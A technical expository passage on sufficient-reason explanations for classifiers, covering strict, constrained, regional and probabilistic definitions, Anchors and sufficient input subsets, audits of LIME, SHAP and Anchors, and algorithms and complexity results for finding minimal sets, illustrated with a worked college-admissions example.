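The strictest test needs no information about who applies to the college or how often, and its guarantee covers profiles nobody has seen yet. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, consider it most useful for safety-critical systems, where a single exception can matter.

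The drawback is that the strict test also counts people who cannot exist. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the "adult" dataset, census records used to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. For one married salesman, the only sufficient reason contains both "married" and "husband". Every husband in the data is married, but the test must also consider unmarried husbands, whom the model might classify differently.

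Such cases make explanations longer. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) searched for the smallest exact reasons in a version of the adult data with eleven features. The reasons they found averaged 4.3 features, but two features were enough to preserve the decision with an average probability of 0.95.

### Only combinations that satisfy known constraints

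If $C$ is a list of constraints that every real individual satisfies, a set $S$ is sufficient under $C$ when

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ such that } (x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) \text{ satisfies } C.$$

Suppose that every applicant with good grades also passes the entrance exam. Tom's good grades then imply that he passed, so {F, G} guarantees his admission without E. Failing the exam alone used to be enough to flip his decision, but the constraint rules out failing it with good grades. This removes {E} from his contrastive sets and leaves {F} and {G}.

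Yu and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Every exact reason computed without the constraints contains a reason that is sufficient with them, and every irreducible contrastive set under the constraints contains one found without them. Explanations of why a decision was made therefore tend to get shorter, while explanations of how to change it tend to get longer. For decision lists (ordered if-then rules) trained on the adult data, the smallest reasons shrank on average from 7.5 features to 3.7, and the smallest contrastive sets grew from 1.0 to 1.6. In extreme cases, a reason shrank from 17 features to 2, and a contrastive set grew from 1 feature to 15. Many one-feature changes that seem to flip a decision may therefore produce combinations of features that no real person has.

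Constraints can also create new reasons that contain none of the old ones. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows three problems that arise when the constraints only filter out impossible inputs.

A reason can be *superfluous*. Suppose that, under the constraint that rain always makes the road wet, a classifier answers yes exactly when it isn't raining and doesn't use the road's condition. When the road is dry, "no rain" is a sufficient reason, but so is "dry road", because a dry road rules out rain. The second explanation is logically correct even though it names a feature the classifier ignores. An organization could therefore truthfully cite a harmless feature while its model relied on a sensitive one.

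A reason can also be *redundant*. Suppose a classifier returns yes for all women and for everyone who is pregnant, and every pregnant person in the example is a woman. A pregnant woman then has two sufficient reasons, "woman" and "pregnant", but the second is redundant because the first already covers everyone who is pregnant.

Finally, the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a classifier takes 21 two-valued features and copies the last one, and a constraint makes the last feature positive exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are. For an individual with every feature positive, the last feature alone is a sufficient reason, but so is any set of ten of the others. There are 184,756 such sets, and the classifier uses none of the features in them.

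Cooper and Amgoud's remedy compares the *coverage* of reasons, the set of possible individuals to whom each reason applies. They discard a reason if another sufficient set covers all the same individuals and some more. "No rain" covers wet roads on rainless days as well as dry ones, so it replaces "dry road". Likewise, "woman" replaces "pregnant", and the last of the 21 features replaces all 184,756 alternatives. But coverage can't separate two features that always agree, because both cover the same individuals. It also makes explanations harder to compute. Using a sample of individuals reduces the computation, but the explanations of different decisions may then no longer be coherent with one another.

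Obtaining the constraints is another difficulty. Some, such as the link between husbands and marriage, follow from what the words mean. Yu and colleagues learn others from the training data, keeping only rules that have no exceptions there. Their program found nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, and the rules were more than 99% accurate on average on records set aside for testing. Even so, an explanation that relies on several rules fails for a person who is an exception to any of them. Their method therefore lists the rules each explanation used, so that readers can reject any rule they doubt.

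### A small region around the input

For images and other numerical data, researchers often ask only that the decision survive small changes. A set $S$ is sufficient within distance $\varepsilon$ if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

If the other pixels in a photograph could take any value, most of the resulting pictures would be noise. Limiting those pixels to a small region around their actual values keeps the test pictures close to the original. As under the strict test, a sufficient set always remains sufficient when features are added to it.

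How much such a set explains depends on the radius. With two-valued features, distance can be the number of features that change. At a radius of 1, the empty set is sufficient for Ines, because she can lose any one of her advantages and still get in. She learns that her admission is robust, but not which features it depends on. At a radius of 2, she has the same three reasons as under the strict test. Rosa, who has nothing in her favor, also gets the empty set at a radius of 1. At a radius of 2, she has two minimal sets, {W} and {G}, because the only way she can get in by changing at most two features is to gain both work experience and good grades. At a radius of 3, she has the same five reasons as under the strict test. In general, a set is sufficient within radius $r$ if it shares a feature with every contrastive set of at most $r$ features, so a small radius leaves out the larger contrastive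 sets.

Regional explanations are hard to check from outside. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers people who pool the decisions and explanations they received to check whether the explanations are honest. The smaller the region each explanation covers, the harder this is, because two people rarely fall into the same region and so have little to compare. When there are many features, an auditor who sees only individual decisions and explanations cannot succeed.

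### Random draws with a threshold

A *δ-sufficient set* has to preserve the decision with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{z}\big[f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x)\big] \ge \delta.$$

If all profiles are equally common, Tom's probabilities are the shares of admitted profiles used to calculate his SHAP score. With F and G held fixed, the classifier admits three of the four matching profiles, so the probability is 0.75. Also fixing his lack of work experience lowers it to 0.5, so a larger set of features can be less sufficient than a smaller one.

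The drop shows that the 0.75 depends partly on work experience that Tom lacks. Two of the three draws that lead to admission give him that experience. {F, G} predicts admission well for applicants in general, but part of its success comes from applicants who, unlike Tom, have work experience.

The threshold decides which sets he gets:

| δ | Tom's minimal δ-sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| above 0.75 | {F, E, G} |
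| above 0.625, up to 0.75 | {F, E}, {F, G}, {E, G} |
| above 0.5, up to 0.625 | {G}, {F, E} |
| above 0.375, up to 0.5 | {F}, {E}, {G} |
| 0.375 or below | the empty set |

At δ = 0.7, Tom's single exact reason is replaced by three tied pairs. F, E and G are each necessary under the strict test, but none is in all three pairs. As the threshold falls, the number of explanations goes from one to three, two, three and back to one. Somebody who chooses δ after seeing this table can therefore choose how many explanations Tom has.

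The result depends on the distribution as well as the threshold. If a share $p$ of applicants have work experience and the other features are as before, each of the three pairs has a probability of $(1 + p)/2$. With $p$ = 0.9 this is 0.95, and good grades alone reach 0.925. With $p$ = 0.1 the pairs reach only 0.55, and {F, E, G} is again the only minimal set at δ = 0.7. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people may need to reassess an explanation method's faithfulness wherever they use it. For example, an explanation of an animal recognizer might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

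Wang and colleagues draw the other features from a model of the real data, given the values that are held fixed, so impossible combinations get little or no weight. They also replace the probability of the same decision with the *expected prediction*, the average of the classifier's probability over the draws. This takes account of how confident the classifier is and is easier to compute for many models. It also separates Tom's three pairs, whose expected predictions are 0.72 for {F, G}, 0.68 for {E, G} and 0.54 for {F, E}. If $T$ is the threshold for a positive decision, $\text{EP}$ the expected prediction and $U$ the highest prediction possible with $S$ held fixed, they prove that

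$$\Pr[\text{same decision}] > \frac{\text{EP} - T}{U - T}.$$

For {F, G}, the bound is (0.7225 − 0.5)/(0.9971 − 0.5), or about 0.45. The true probability is 0.75, so the bound holds but is loose.

### What the loss of monotonicity costs

Under the strict test, removing a feature can only weaken a set, so checking one removal at a time is enough to tell whether the set is minimal. This shortcut fails when the other features are drawn at random. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features in which the output is negative only when exactly two of them are positive. For an individual with all three positive, the full set has a probability of 1. Removing any one or two features lowers it to 1/2, but removing all three gives 5/8, because five of the eight possible profiles have a positive output. At δ =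 5/8, removing any single feature makes the set insufficient, yet the full set isn't minimal because the empty set is also δ-sufficient.

Even in Tom's simpler case, a method that tries each feature only once can stop too early. Suppose it starts from all four features at δ = 0.7 and tries to drop F, E, G and W in that order. It has to keep F, E and G, because dropping any of them while W is in the set lowers the probability to 0.5. It then drops W and returns {F, E, G}, although it could now drop any one of those three. A second pass would fix this, but no number of passes helps with the example from Arenas and colleagues.

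They also prove that the difficulty extends beyond one method. For a decision tree, finding an exact sufficient reason is easy. But if δ may be less than 1, no efficient method can find a minimal δ-sufficient set for every tree unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a smallest such set is hard for every fixed δ, including 1.

The problem becomes tractable again for monotone trees, and the admissions classifier shows why. For an admitted applicant, dropping a negative value never lowers the probability of admission when the draws are uniform, so one can drop all the negative values first. Dropping any of the remaining positive values never raises the probability, so checking one removal at a time works as before.

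For other models, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, settle for sets from which no single feature can be removed. They cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of such sets were truly minimal, so cases like the empty-set example seem to be rare in practice, at least for trees. On binarized neural networks, whose internal signals take only two values, their sets had between a third and two thirds fewer features than exact reasons. In their worked example, as in Tom's case, an individual has one exact reason of three features. At a threshold of 0.7 there are two minimal sets, one with the third feature alone and one with the other two, and the order in which features are removed determines which one the method returns.

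A probabilistic reason is also harder for the reader to use, because learning another true fact can weaken it. Knowing only {F, G} gives Tom a 0.75 probability of admission, but adding the fact that he has no work experience lowers it to 0.5. The set {F, E, G} guarantees his admission, so no further true fact about him can weaken it.

### Anchors

The best-known method based on random draws is *Anchors*, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2018. An anchor is a rule such as "if these words are present, the review is positive". *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) defines an anchor for a document as a set of words that keeps the decision the same, with more than a chosen probability, when the rest of the document varies in the neighborhood of the original. For numerical data, the rule describes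 a box around the input.

Anchors builds a rule by adding conditions and keeps a few of the best candidates at each size. It estimates a candidate's *precision*, the probability that the decision stays the same, by generating inputs that satisfy the rule and running the classifier on them. So it works with any classifier, including one that the user can only query. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the sample and how the method generates it.

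One input can have several valid anchors. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) contrasts this with SHAP, which always has a single answer for any fixed way of filling in the unknown features. At a threshold of 0.7, any of Tom's three pairs would qualify as an anchor. If a program prints only one of them, the reader can't tell from the output that the other two exist.

Wang and colleagues tested how close Anchors comes to its stated precision when the draws follow the data. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten threes from fives and ran Anchors on 50 test images with a target precision of 0.95. For each explanation, they then drew 10,000 completions from a model of the real images. The average precision was 0.66. Their own method reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten. On the adult data, Anchors averaged 0.98 with two features. Part of the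 shortfall on the images is probably because Anchors measures precision on variations it generates itself, not on draws from the data, but a user would still be wrong to read "95%" as the precision on real images.

### Masks and sufficient input subsets

We can also avoid both sampling and exhaustive checks by giving each of the other features a fixed value. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) do this in *What made you do this?*, replacing each masked feature with its average value in the data. A subset is sufficient if the model's output still reaches the decision threshold $\tau$, and they call a minimal one a *sufficient input subset*.

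The method finds a subset by *backward selection*. Starting from the complete input, it repeatedly masks the feature whose masking lowers the output least, until every feature is masked. The features masked last should be the most important. It then restores features in reverse order until the output reaches $\tau$ again, and the restored features form the subset. To look for further evidence, it masks this subset permanently and repeats the search on the other features. It stops when the remaining features no longer produce the decision. The resulting subsets have no features in common.

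In one example, a neural network predicts a reviewer's aroma rating from the text of a beer review. A long review of a barrel-aged barleywine contained three separate subsets of words, each of which was enough for the network to predict a high rating with every other word masked.

One can run the search by hand for Ines, using negative values as the mask. Masking E lowers the probability least, followed by F, W and G. Restoring G and then W raises the probability to 0.9057, so the first subset is {W, G}. With those two masked, F and E give 0.0060 and the search ends. The collection contains only {W, G}, although Ines has two more exact reasons. Both share a feature with {W, G}, so a collection without overlaps excludes them. A collection with one subset is therefore no evidence that the explanation is unique. Carter and colleagues chose subsets that don't overlap to keep the computation feasible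 and the list short.

The mask causes no error in that example, because the classifier is monotone and negative values are the worst case for Ines. A different mask changes the answer. A naive Bayes classifier can treat a feature as unknown by leaving out its multiplier, and each of Ines's four positive features is then sufficient alone, with probabilities of 0.80 for W, 0.79 for G, 0.60 for F and 0.53 for E. But an applicant who passed the exam and has negative values for everything else has a probability of 0.0006. "The exam pass was sufficient" is therefore true if the rest of the form is blank but false if the rest is negative. This mask also breaks monotonicity, since Tom's exam pass gives 0.53 alone but about 0.05 together with his lack of work experience.

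When every feature is unknown, the classifier rejects at its prior probability of 0.30, so the method would return nothing for Rosa's rejection. Carter and colleagues accept this, reasoning that it is hard to say which part of an input is responsible for a default decision. They are mainly interested in unusual decisions. But a rejected applicant may want an explanation precisely because rejection is the default.

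The most common objection to masks is that they produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. A model's output for a few original pixels on a gray background may reveal little about how it treats real pictures. Bassan and colleagues warn that searching for the smallest set can make this worse, because the search tests many such inputs and may settle on a set that passes only because the model behaves oddly on them. Carter and colleagues found that filling in averages changed predictions about as much as filling in values drawn at random from the data, while zeros had a larger effect. This is some evidence that the average is a fairly neutral filler, but not that either kind of filled-in input is realistic. The objection is weaker for language models trained on text with a special mask symbol, since masked text then resembles their training data.

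Bassan and colleagues also measured how often sets that pass one test pass another. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and recorded the share of test images for which each method's set preserved the decision:

| What happened to the other pixels | Anchors | Sufficient input subsets |
|---|---|---|
| small changes, chosen to flip the decision | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| random values | 91.1% | 90.7% |
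| all black | 16.1% | 46.1% |

The subsets in the first row contained only 2.4% of the pixels on average, and sets that small could score highly because few small changes flip the network's decision whatever one holds fixed, as with Ines at a radius of 1. The attack may also miss damaging changes that exist, which would inflate the figures in that row. The low figure for sufficient input subsets in the last row may partly reflect the use of black instead of the average values that Carter and colleagues recommend. Even so, the same sets look almost perfect under one test and poor under another, so a sufficiency rate can't be interpreted without knowing which test produced it.

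Their solution is to train the network to produce a sufficient set along with each prediction. The training data also includes the filled-in inputs, so these are less unlike what the network was trained on. With black as the filler, its sets passed the test for 96.5% of the digits but contained 23.7% of the pixels. Accuracy changed little on most tasks but fell by 4.7% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This approach cannot explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

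### Audits of Anchors, LIME and SHAP

Since Anchors samples nearby inputs, its rules may not pass the strict test. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked them with a logical solver that either proves a set of conditions sufficient or produces a counterexample. For a small model that sorts animals into classes, Anchors explained why a pit viper is classified as a reptile with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset fits the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian, so the rule is not sufficient. An exact reason for the pit viper has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

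They repeated the check on five datasets about income, loans, reoffending and credit, using boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They also tested LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behavior near one input and gives each feature a weight. LIME requires the user to set how many features it reports, so they used the number of features in an exact reason.

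| Dataset | Anchors: not sufficient | LIME: not sufficient | Average size, Anchors | Average size, exact reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The difference in length between anchors and exact reasons largely explains the failures. On the lending data, exact reasons were about as short as anchors, and nearly all anchors passed. On the German credit data, exact reasons needed nine features on average, while anchors had about two. Not every failure is an error, because Anchors guarantees only that its rule holds with high probability, and an anchor fails this check if even one possible input is a counterexample. But the results do show that an anchor can't substitute for a sufficient reason.

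The 2019 audit didn't include SHAP and allowed impossible combinations as counterexamples. Yu and colleagues dealt with both points in 2022, using 62 datasets derived from 24 original ones. They ran the check once with every combination allowed and once with only those that satisfied the rules learned from the data. The table gives the average share of explanations that failed, first without the rules and then with them:

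| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94%, then 69% | 62%, then 39% | 92%, then 52% |
| SHAP | 51%, then 8% | 27%, then 6% | 41%, then 5% |
| Anchors | 76%, then 26% | 86%, then 27% | 93%, then 30% |

Many of the original failures therefore depended on counterexamples that break a pattern in the data. Whether those counterexamples should count depends on how much one trusts the learned rules, but even with the rules applied, about a quarter or more of the anchors failed.

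SHAP's low failure rates don't mean that it finds sufficient reasons. SHAP scores every feature, so Yu and colleagues had to turn the scores into a set, and they took all the features whose scores supported the decision. This set is often large, and large sets pass more easily. Most of the SHAP sets that passed contained surplus features. For Tom, the rule happens to give exactly {F, E, G}. Ines's four scores are all positive, so the rule gives all four of her features, which would be sufficient for anybody.

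## Finding a minimal set

Checking every subset by hand is feasible for four features, but thirty features have more than a billion subsets. A simple algorithm finds one sufficient reason with a single check per feature. That reason may not be the smallest, which is much harder to find for most kinds of model. Except where a radius is given, the features outside the subset may take every combination of values.

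### The deletion algorithm

The *deletion algorithm* starts from a set that is certain to be sufficient and removes whatever it can:

1. Start with all of the individual's features.
2. Choose a feature that has not had its turn, and check whether the current set would still be sufficient without it.
3. If so, drop the feature. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Stop when every feature has had its turn.

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Chinneck and Dravnieks in 1991.

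The set that remains, $S$, is irreducible. The algorithm kept each feature $i$ in $S$ because the set it had at that point, $T$, was not sufficient without $i$. Later steps only removed features, so $S$ without $i$ is a subset of $T$ without $i$. A subset of an insufficient set is also insufficient, because it leaves more features free to vary. Removing $i$ from $S$ would therefore make $S$ insufficient. The argument assumes that sufficiency is monotone, which is why one pass may not be enough for δ-sufficient sets.

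Which irreducible set we get depends on the order. Here are two runs for Ines, who has every feature positive:

| Order | Feature tried | Set without it | Worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, F, E, G | W | {F, E, G} | 0.6105, admit | drop W |
| | F | {E, G} | 0.1438, reject | keep F |
| | E | {F, G} | 0.2933, reject | keep E |
| | G | {F, E} | 0.0060, reject | keep G |
| F, E, W, G | F | {W, E, G} | 0.9732, admit | drop F |
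| | E | {W, G} | 0.9057, admit | drop E |
| | W | {G} | 0.0426, reject | keep W |
| | G | {W} | 0.0354, reject | keep G |

The first run ends at {F, E, G} and the second at {W, G}. For Ines, the first feature tried determines the result. Of the 24 possible orders, the twelve that begin with F or E end at {W, G}, the six that begin with W end at {F, E, G}, and the six that begin with G end at {W, F, E}. For any individual, some order leads to each sufficient reason. If we try all the features outside a reason first, we remove them all, because every set along the way still contains the reason. A program that tries spreadsheet columns from left to right may therefore give Ines a different explanation if somebody rearranges them.

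A common remedy is to try removing the least influential features first. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) start with the pixels to which the network's output is least sensitive, since these are the most likely to be removable. For Ines, this order is E, F, W, G, which gives {W, G}. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. But although a bad order can produce a set larger than the smallest sufficient one, the set will still be sufficient and have no features that could be removed.

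Running checks in parallel saves time, but Boumazouza and colleagues show that it is safe only for deciding which features to keep. If removing a single feature from the full set breaks the guarantee, that feature is necessary and has to stay whatever else is removed. For Tom, who lacks only work experience, four simultaneous checks identify F, E and G as necessary, and a fifth confirms that they are enough. Parallel checks are not safe for deciding which features to remove. Any one of Ines's four features can be removed if the other three stay, but removing all four leaves the empty set, which guarantees nothing. VeriX+, a 2024 tool for neural networks, instead saves checks by using binary search to find blocks of consecutive features that can be removed together, and it ends with the same set as one-by-one deletion.

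The proof also holds if the algorithm starts from a smaller set that has been checked to be sufficient, even one found by a faster, less careful method. Every intermediate set is also sufficient, so stopping early still gives a valid guarantee, though the set may include unnecessary features.

### Checking one set

The algorithm needs few checks, so whether it is practical depends on how long each one takes. Each check searches for a counterexample, an input that shares the individual's values for the features in the set but gets a different output. With $k$ free two-valued features there are $2^k$ inputs to try, and with continuous features there are infinitely many. Practical methods use the model's structure instead of trying every input.

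**Linear models.** A linear model multiplies each feature's value $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and compares the total with a threshold. The free features contribute separately, so we can find the worst case by setting each to its own worst value. If feature $j$ ranges from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the lowest possible total with $S$ held fixed is

$$s_{\min}(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \min(w_j l_j,\; w_j u_j).$$

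A positive decision is guaranteed if this total still reaches the threshold. The check takes one pass over the features.

The admissions classifier becomes linear when we take logarithms, because multiplying odds turns into adding log-odds. An applicant with four negative values has log-odds of −8.68, and the college admits at 0 or above. Making a feature positive adds a fixed amount, the gap between the logarithms of its two multipliers:

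| Feature | W | F | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds gap | 5.38 | 2.23 | 1.33 | 5.57 |

A set of positive features guarantees admission exactly when its gaps add up to at least 8.68. The gaps for {F, E, G} add up to 9.13, which is enough, while those for {F, G} add up to only 7.80.

The tests on an individual's path through a decision tree always form a sufficient set, but that set often includes features that aren't needed. Audemard and colleagues use the running example of a tree that recognizes Cattleya orchids from four features. For a plant with all four, the path tests all of them, although fragrant flowers and a sympodial habit (new shoots branch off sideways) are enough for the prediction.

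To check a set, we go through the leaves that give the opposite decision. The set is sufficient if its values contradict at least one test on the path to each of these leaves. If they contradict none of the tests on some path, an input can have those values and still follow the path to the other decision. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree. The tree that tests W, G, F and E in that order has five paths to a rejection:

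| Path to a rejection | Ines's features that block it | Tom's features that block it |
|---|---|---|
| W −, G − | W, G | G |
| W −, G +, F − | W, F | F |
| W −, G +, F +, E − | W, E | E |
| W +, G −, F − | F, G | W, F, G |
| W +, G −, F +, E − | E, G | W, E, G |

For Ines, {W, G} blocks every path, but {F, E} doesn't block the first. Tom's own path tests all four features, but F, E and G block every rejection path without W.

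**Tree ensembles.** A random forest takes a vote among many trees, and a boosted model adds up numbers attached to their leaves. It is easy to find the leaf in each tree that counts most against the prediction, but these leaves may be incompatible, since one may require W to be positive and another require it to be negative. Checking whether a set is sufficient therefore means looking for a single input that changes the combined prediction of all the trees, which is hard in general.

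Programs usually use a logic solver for this search. A *SAT solver* takes a list of true-or-false conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that there are none. For a random forest, the conditions describe which leaf each tree reaches, fix the features in the set, and require most trees to vote for a different class. If no values meet all of these conditions, the set is sufficient.

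A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of its trees, so it suits a *MaxSAT solver*, which must meet every hard condition and maximizes the total weight of the soft conditions it meets. The hard conditions describe the trees and the fixed features, and each leaf has a soft condition weighted by what it contributes to the rival decision. The set is sufficient if even the maximum can't overturn the decision. For example, four one-test trees reproduce the admissions decisions if W and G are worth 2 points each, F and E are worth 1 point each, and the college admits at 4 points. With F, E and G fixed for Ines, the worst total is 4, so the set is sufficient. With only F and G fixed, the worst total is 3, so the set isn't sufficient. These trees share no features, so they can all reach their worst leaves at once. In a large ensemble, the worst leaves often conflict, and the solver's running time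 can grow exponentially in the worst case.

**Neural networks.** Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple function. The common *ReLU* function leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, write the check as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a neuron's sum $a$ lies between a negative bound $\ell$ and a positive bound $u$, its output $y$ satisfies

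$$y \ge a,\qquad y \ge 0,\qquad y \le a - \ell(1-z),\qquad y \le uz,\qquad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

When $z$ is 1, the constraints force $y$ to equal $a$, and when $z$ is 0, they force it to be 0. The solver searches for an input that has the fixed values and on which some other class scores at least as high as the predicted class. If no such input exists, the set is sufficient.

Each neuron that might be on or off doubles the number of patterns the solver may have to check. Programs that answer such questions about a network are called *verifiers*. Bassan and colleagues note that a single query is NP-complete, and a picture with 784 pixels requires 784 queries.

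### The smallest set for a linear model

The deletion algorithm may give Ines three features when two would be enough. For a linear model, we can avoid this by adding features in order of their gaps, largest first, until the total reaches the amount needed. G gives 5.57 and W brings the total to 10.94, which exceeds the 8.68 needed, so the smallest reason is {W, G}.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* proves that this method always finds a smallest sufficient reason. Suppose it stops after $k$ features. The total of the $k-1$ largest gaps was too small, and no other $k-1$ features can have a larger total, so every sufficient set has at least $k$ features. Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ features. The deletion algorithm also finds a smallest reason if it tries to remove features in order from smallest gap to largest, because once one gap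 is too large to remove, all the later ones are too.

For Tom, W counts as 0 because his value is already the worst, and the method has to take G, F and E. For Rosa, whose features are all negative, we start from the best case of 5.83 and subtract gaps until the total is below 0. Sorting gives {W, G} but does not show that four other pairs would also have guaranteed her rejection.

The paper extends the method to models with a *reject option*, which make no decision when the evidence is too weak. Suppose the college interviews everyone whose log-odds lie between −1 and 1 (a probability between 0.27 and 0.73). Tom, at 0.6105, now gets an interview. A sufficient reason for the interview must keep his log-odds within both limits. Gaining work experience would raise them above 1, and losing F or G would lower them below −1, but failing the exam would only lower them to 0.2933. His one sufficient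 reason for the interview is therefore {W, F, G}. It includes W, which was irrelevant to his admission, and omits E, which was necessary for it.

Sorting doesn't work for abstentions, because fixing a feature may help meet the upper limit but not the lower one. The paper instead uses an integer program that minimizes the number of fixed features subject to both limits. This problem is NP-hard, but the program solved it quickly on all ten datasets tested.

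### Why trees and networks are harder

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, turn the search into a yes-or-no question: does this individual have a sufficient set of at most $k$ features? An efficient method can always answer it for a linear model. For a decision tree, the question is NP-complete, which means that a proposed set is easy to check but no efficient method can answer every case unless P = NP. (Global sufficient sets reverse this order of difficulty.)

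The difference comes from how features combine. In a linear model, fixing a feature contributes the same amount whatever else we fix. In a tree, each path to the opposite decision gives a list of features that could block it, and the value of fixing a feature depends on which paths the others already block. Choosing the fewest features that include at least one from every list is the *hitting set* problem, a classic hard problem in which a sensible first choice can lead to a larger set than necessary. For example, suppose the lists are {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, e}, {c, f} and {d, g}. Feature a appears most often, but a set that includes it needs three more features, while b, c and d are enough without it.

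Neural networks add a second difficulty, which is checking a candidate set. The question is whether some small set of features, held at their current values, keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take. Checking a set takes one pass over the leaves of a tree, but for a network it is itself a hard search, so even someone who guesses the right set may be unable to confirm it in reasonable time. Bassan and colleagues prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks, including those with continuous inputs. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ would be in NP if hard inner questions, such as this check, could be answered instantly. Most computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ contains problems harder than any in NP.

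| Model | Checking one set | Finding a smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one pass over the features | sorting |
| Decision tree | one pass over the leaves | NP-complete |
| Neural network | NP-complete search for a counterexample | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

With $n$ features, it is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard to guarantee a set close to the smallest size, even when the allowed factor grows only a little more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. Replacing the other features with a fixed mask makes it easy to check whether a set is sufficient, but finding a smallest one remains NP-complete. These are worst-case results and don't rule out doing well on a particular network.

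### Two exact methods

For a tree, a MaxSAT solver can find a smallest reason directly. Each path to the opposite decision becomes a hard condition that we must fix at least one of the features that block it. Each feature also has a soft condition of weight 1, which is to leave it free. For Ines the hard conditions are

$$(W \lor G)\land(W \lor F)\land(W \lor E)\land(F \lor G)\land(E \lor G),$$

where a letter is true if we fix that feature. The solver wants to leave as many features free as possible. It can leave out F and E and still meet all five conditions with W and G, and no single feature meets them all. MaxSAT solvers are also exponential in the worst case, but they discard large groups of candidates at once.

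The five conditions are Ines's five irreducible contrastive sets, because the features that block a rejecting path are the ones she would have to change to follow that path. Her sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of these five sets, by the duality that Ignatiev and colleagues proved.

We can use the duality to derive all of Ines's reasons. Since {W, G} is a contrastive set, every reason must include W or G. If a reason includes both, it contains a feature from each of the other four sets, which gives {W, G}. If it includes W but not G, then {F, G} and {E, G} require F and E, which gives {W, F, E}. If it includes G but not W, then {W, F} and {W, E} require F and E, which gives {F, E, G}.

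A network has no list of paths from which to read off the contrastive sets, but a program can discover them as it needs them. It proposes the smallest set that touches every contrastive set found so far, and then checks whether the proposal is sufficient. If it isn't, the check produces a counterexample, and the features on which the counterexample differs from the individual form a new contrastive set. The program restores features to the individual's values one at a time until the new set is irreducible, adds it to the list and proposes again. Here is one possible run for Ines:

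| Round | Smallest set that touches all known contrastive sets | Counterexample after restoring features (W F E G) | New contrastive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set | + + − − | {E, G} |
| 2 | {E} | + − + − | {F, G} |
| 3 | {G} | − + − + | {W, E} |
| 4 | {E, G} | − − + + | {W, F} |
| 5 | {W, G} | none | |

The fifth proposal is sufficient, so the search ends. It must be a smallest reason, because every sufficient set touches all the contrastive sets, and no smaller set touches even the four on the list. The program didn't need the fifth contrastive set, but it would have if it had proposed {F, E} in round 5, which was possible because {F, E} also touches the first four. On larger models, the number of contrastive sets a program must collect can grow exponentially, and each round includes a hard search of its own.

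### How far exact methods reach

Because of the computation required, most recent work on neural networks looks for an irreducible reason rather than a smallest one, and tries to make each check faster.

Gomes and colleagues first try *bound propagation*, which pushes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. In their small example, the first input is 0.7 and the second may vary from 0.2 to 0.5. The predicted class then scores between 1.1 and 1.7, and the other class between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges don't overlap, so the second input can be dropped without calling the solver. When the ranges do overlap, the method is inconclusive, because the true ranges may be narrower. They then call the solver, which now has tighter bounds and fewer neurons that could be either on or off.

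Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, split an input feature's range in half and check each half separately. A set of features is sufficient if it passes in both halves, and a counterexample in either is enough to keep a feature in the set. Some neurons may be always on or always off within a half, which makes the solver's task simpler. They tested networks with 16 neurons per layer on five datasets with 9 to 25 features. On the deepest networks, which had four hidden layers, slicing three features cut the total time from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds for heart disease and from 6,156 to 3,867 seconds for credit applications, but raised it from 463 to 626 seconds for hepatitis. Slicing never helped on networks with two hidden layers. Each additional sliced feature doubles the number of pieces to check. They chose the features at random, so a better choice might give steadier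 results.

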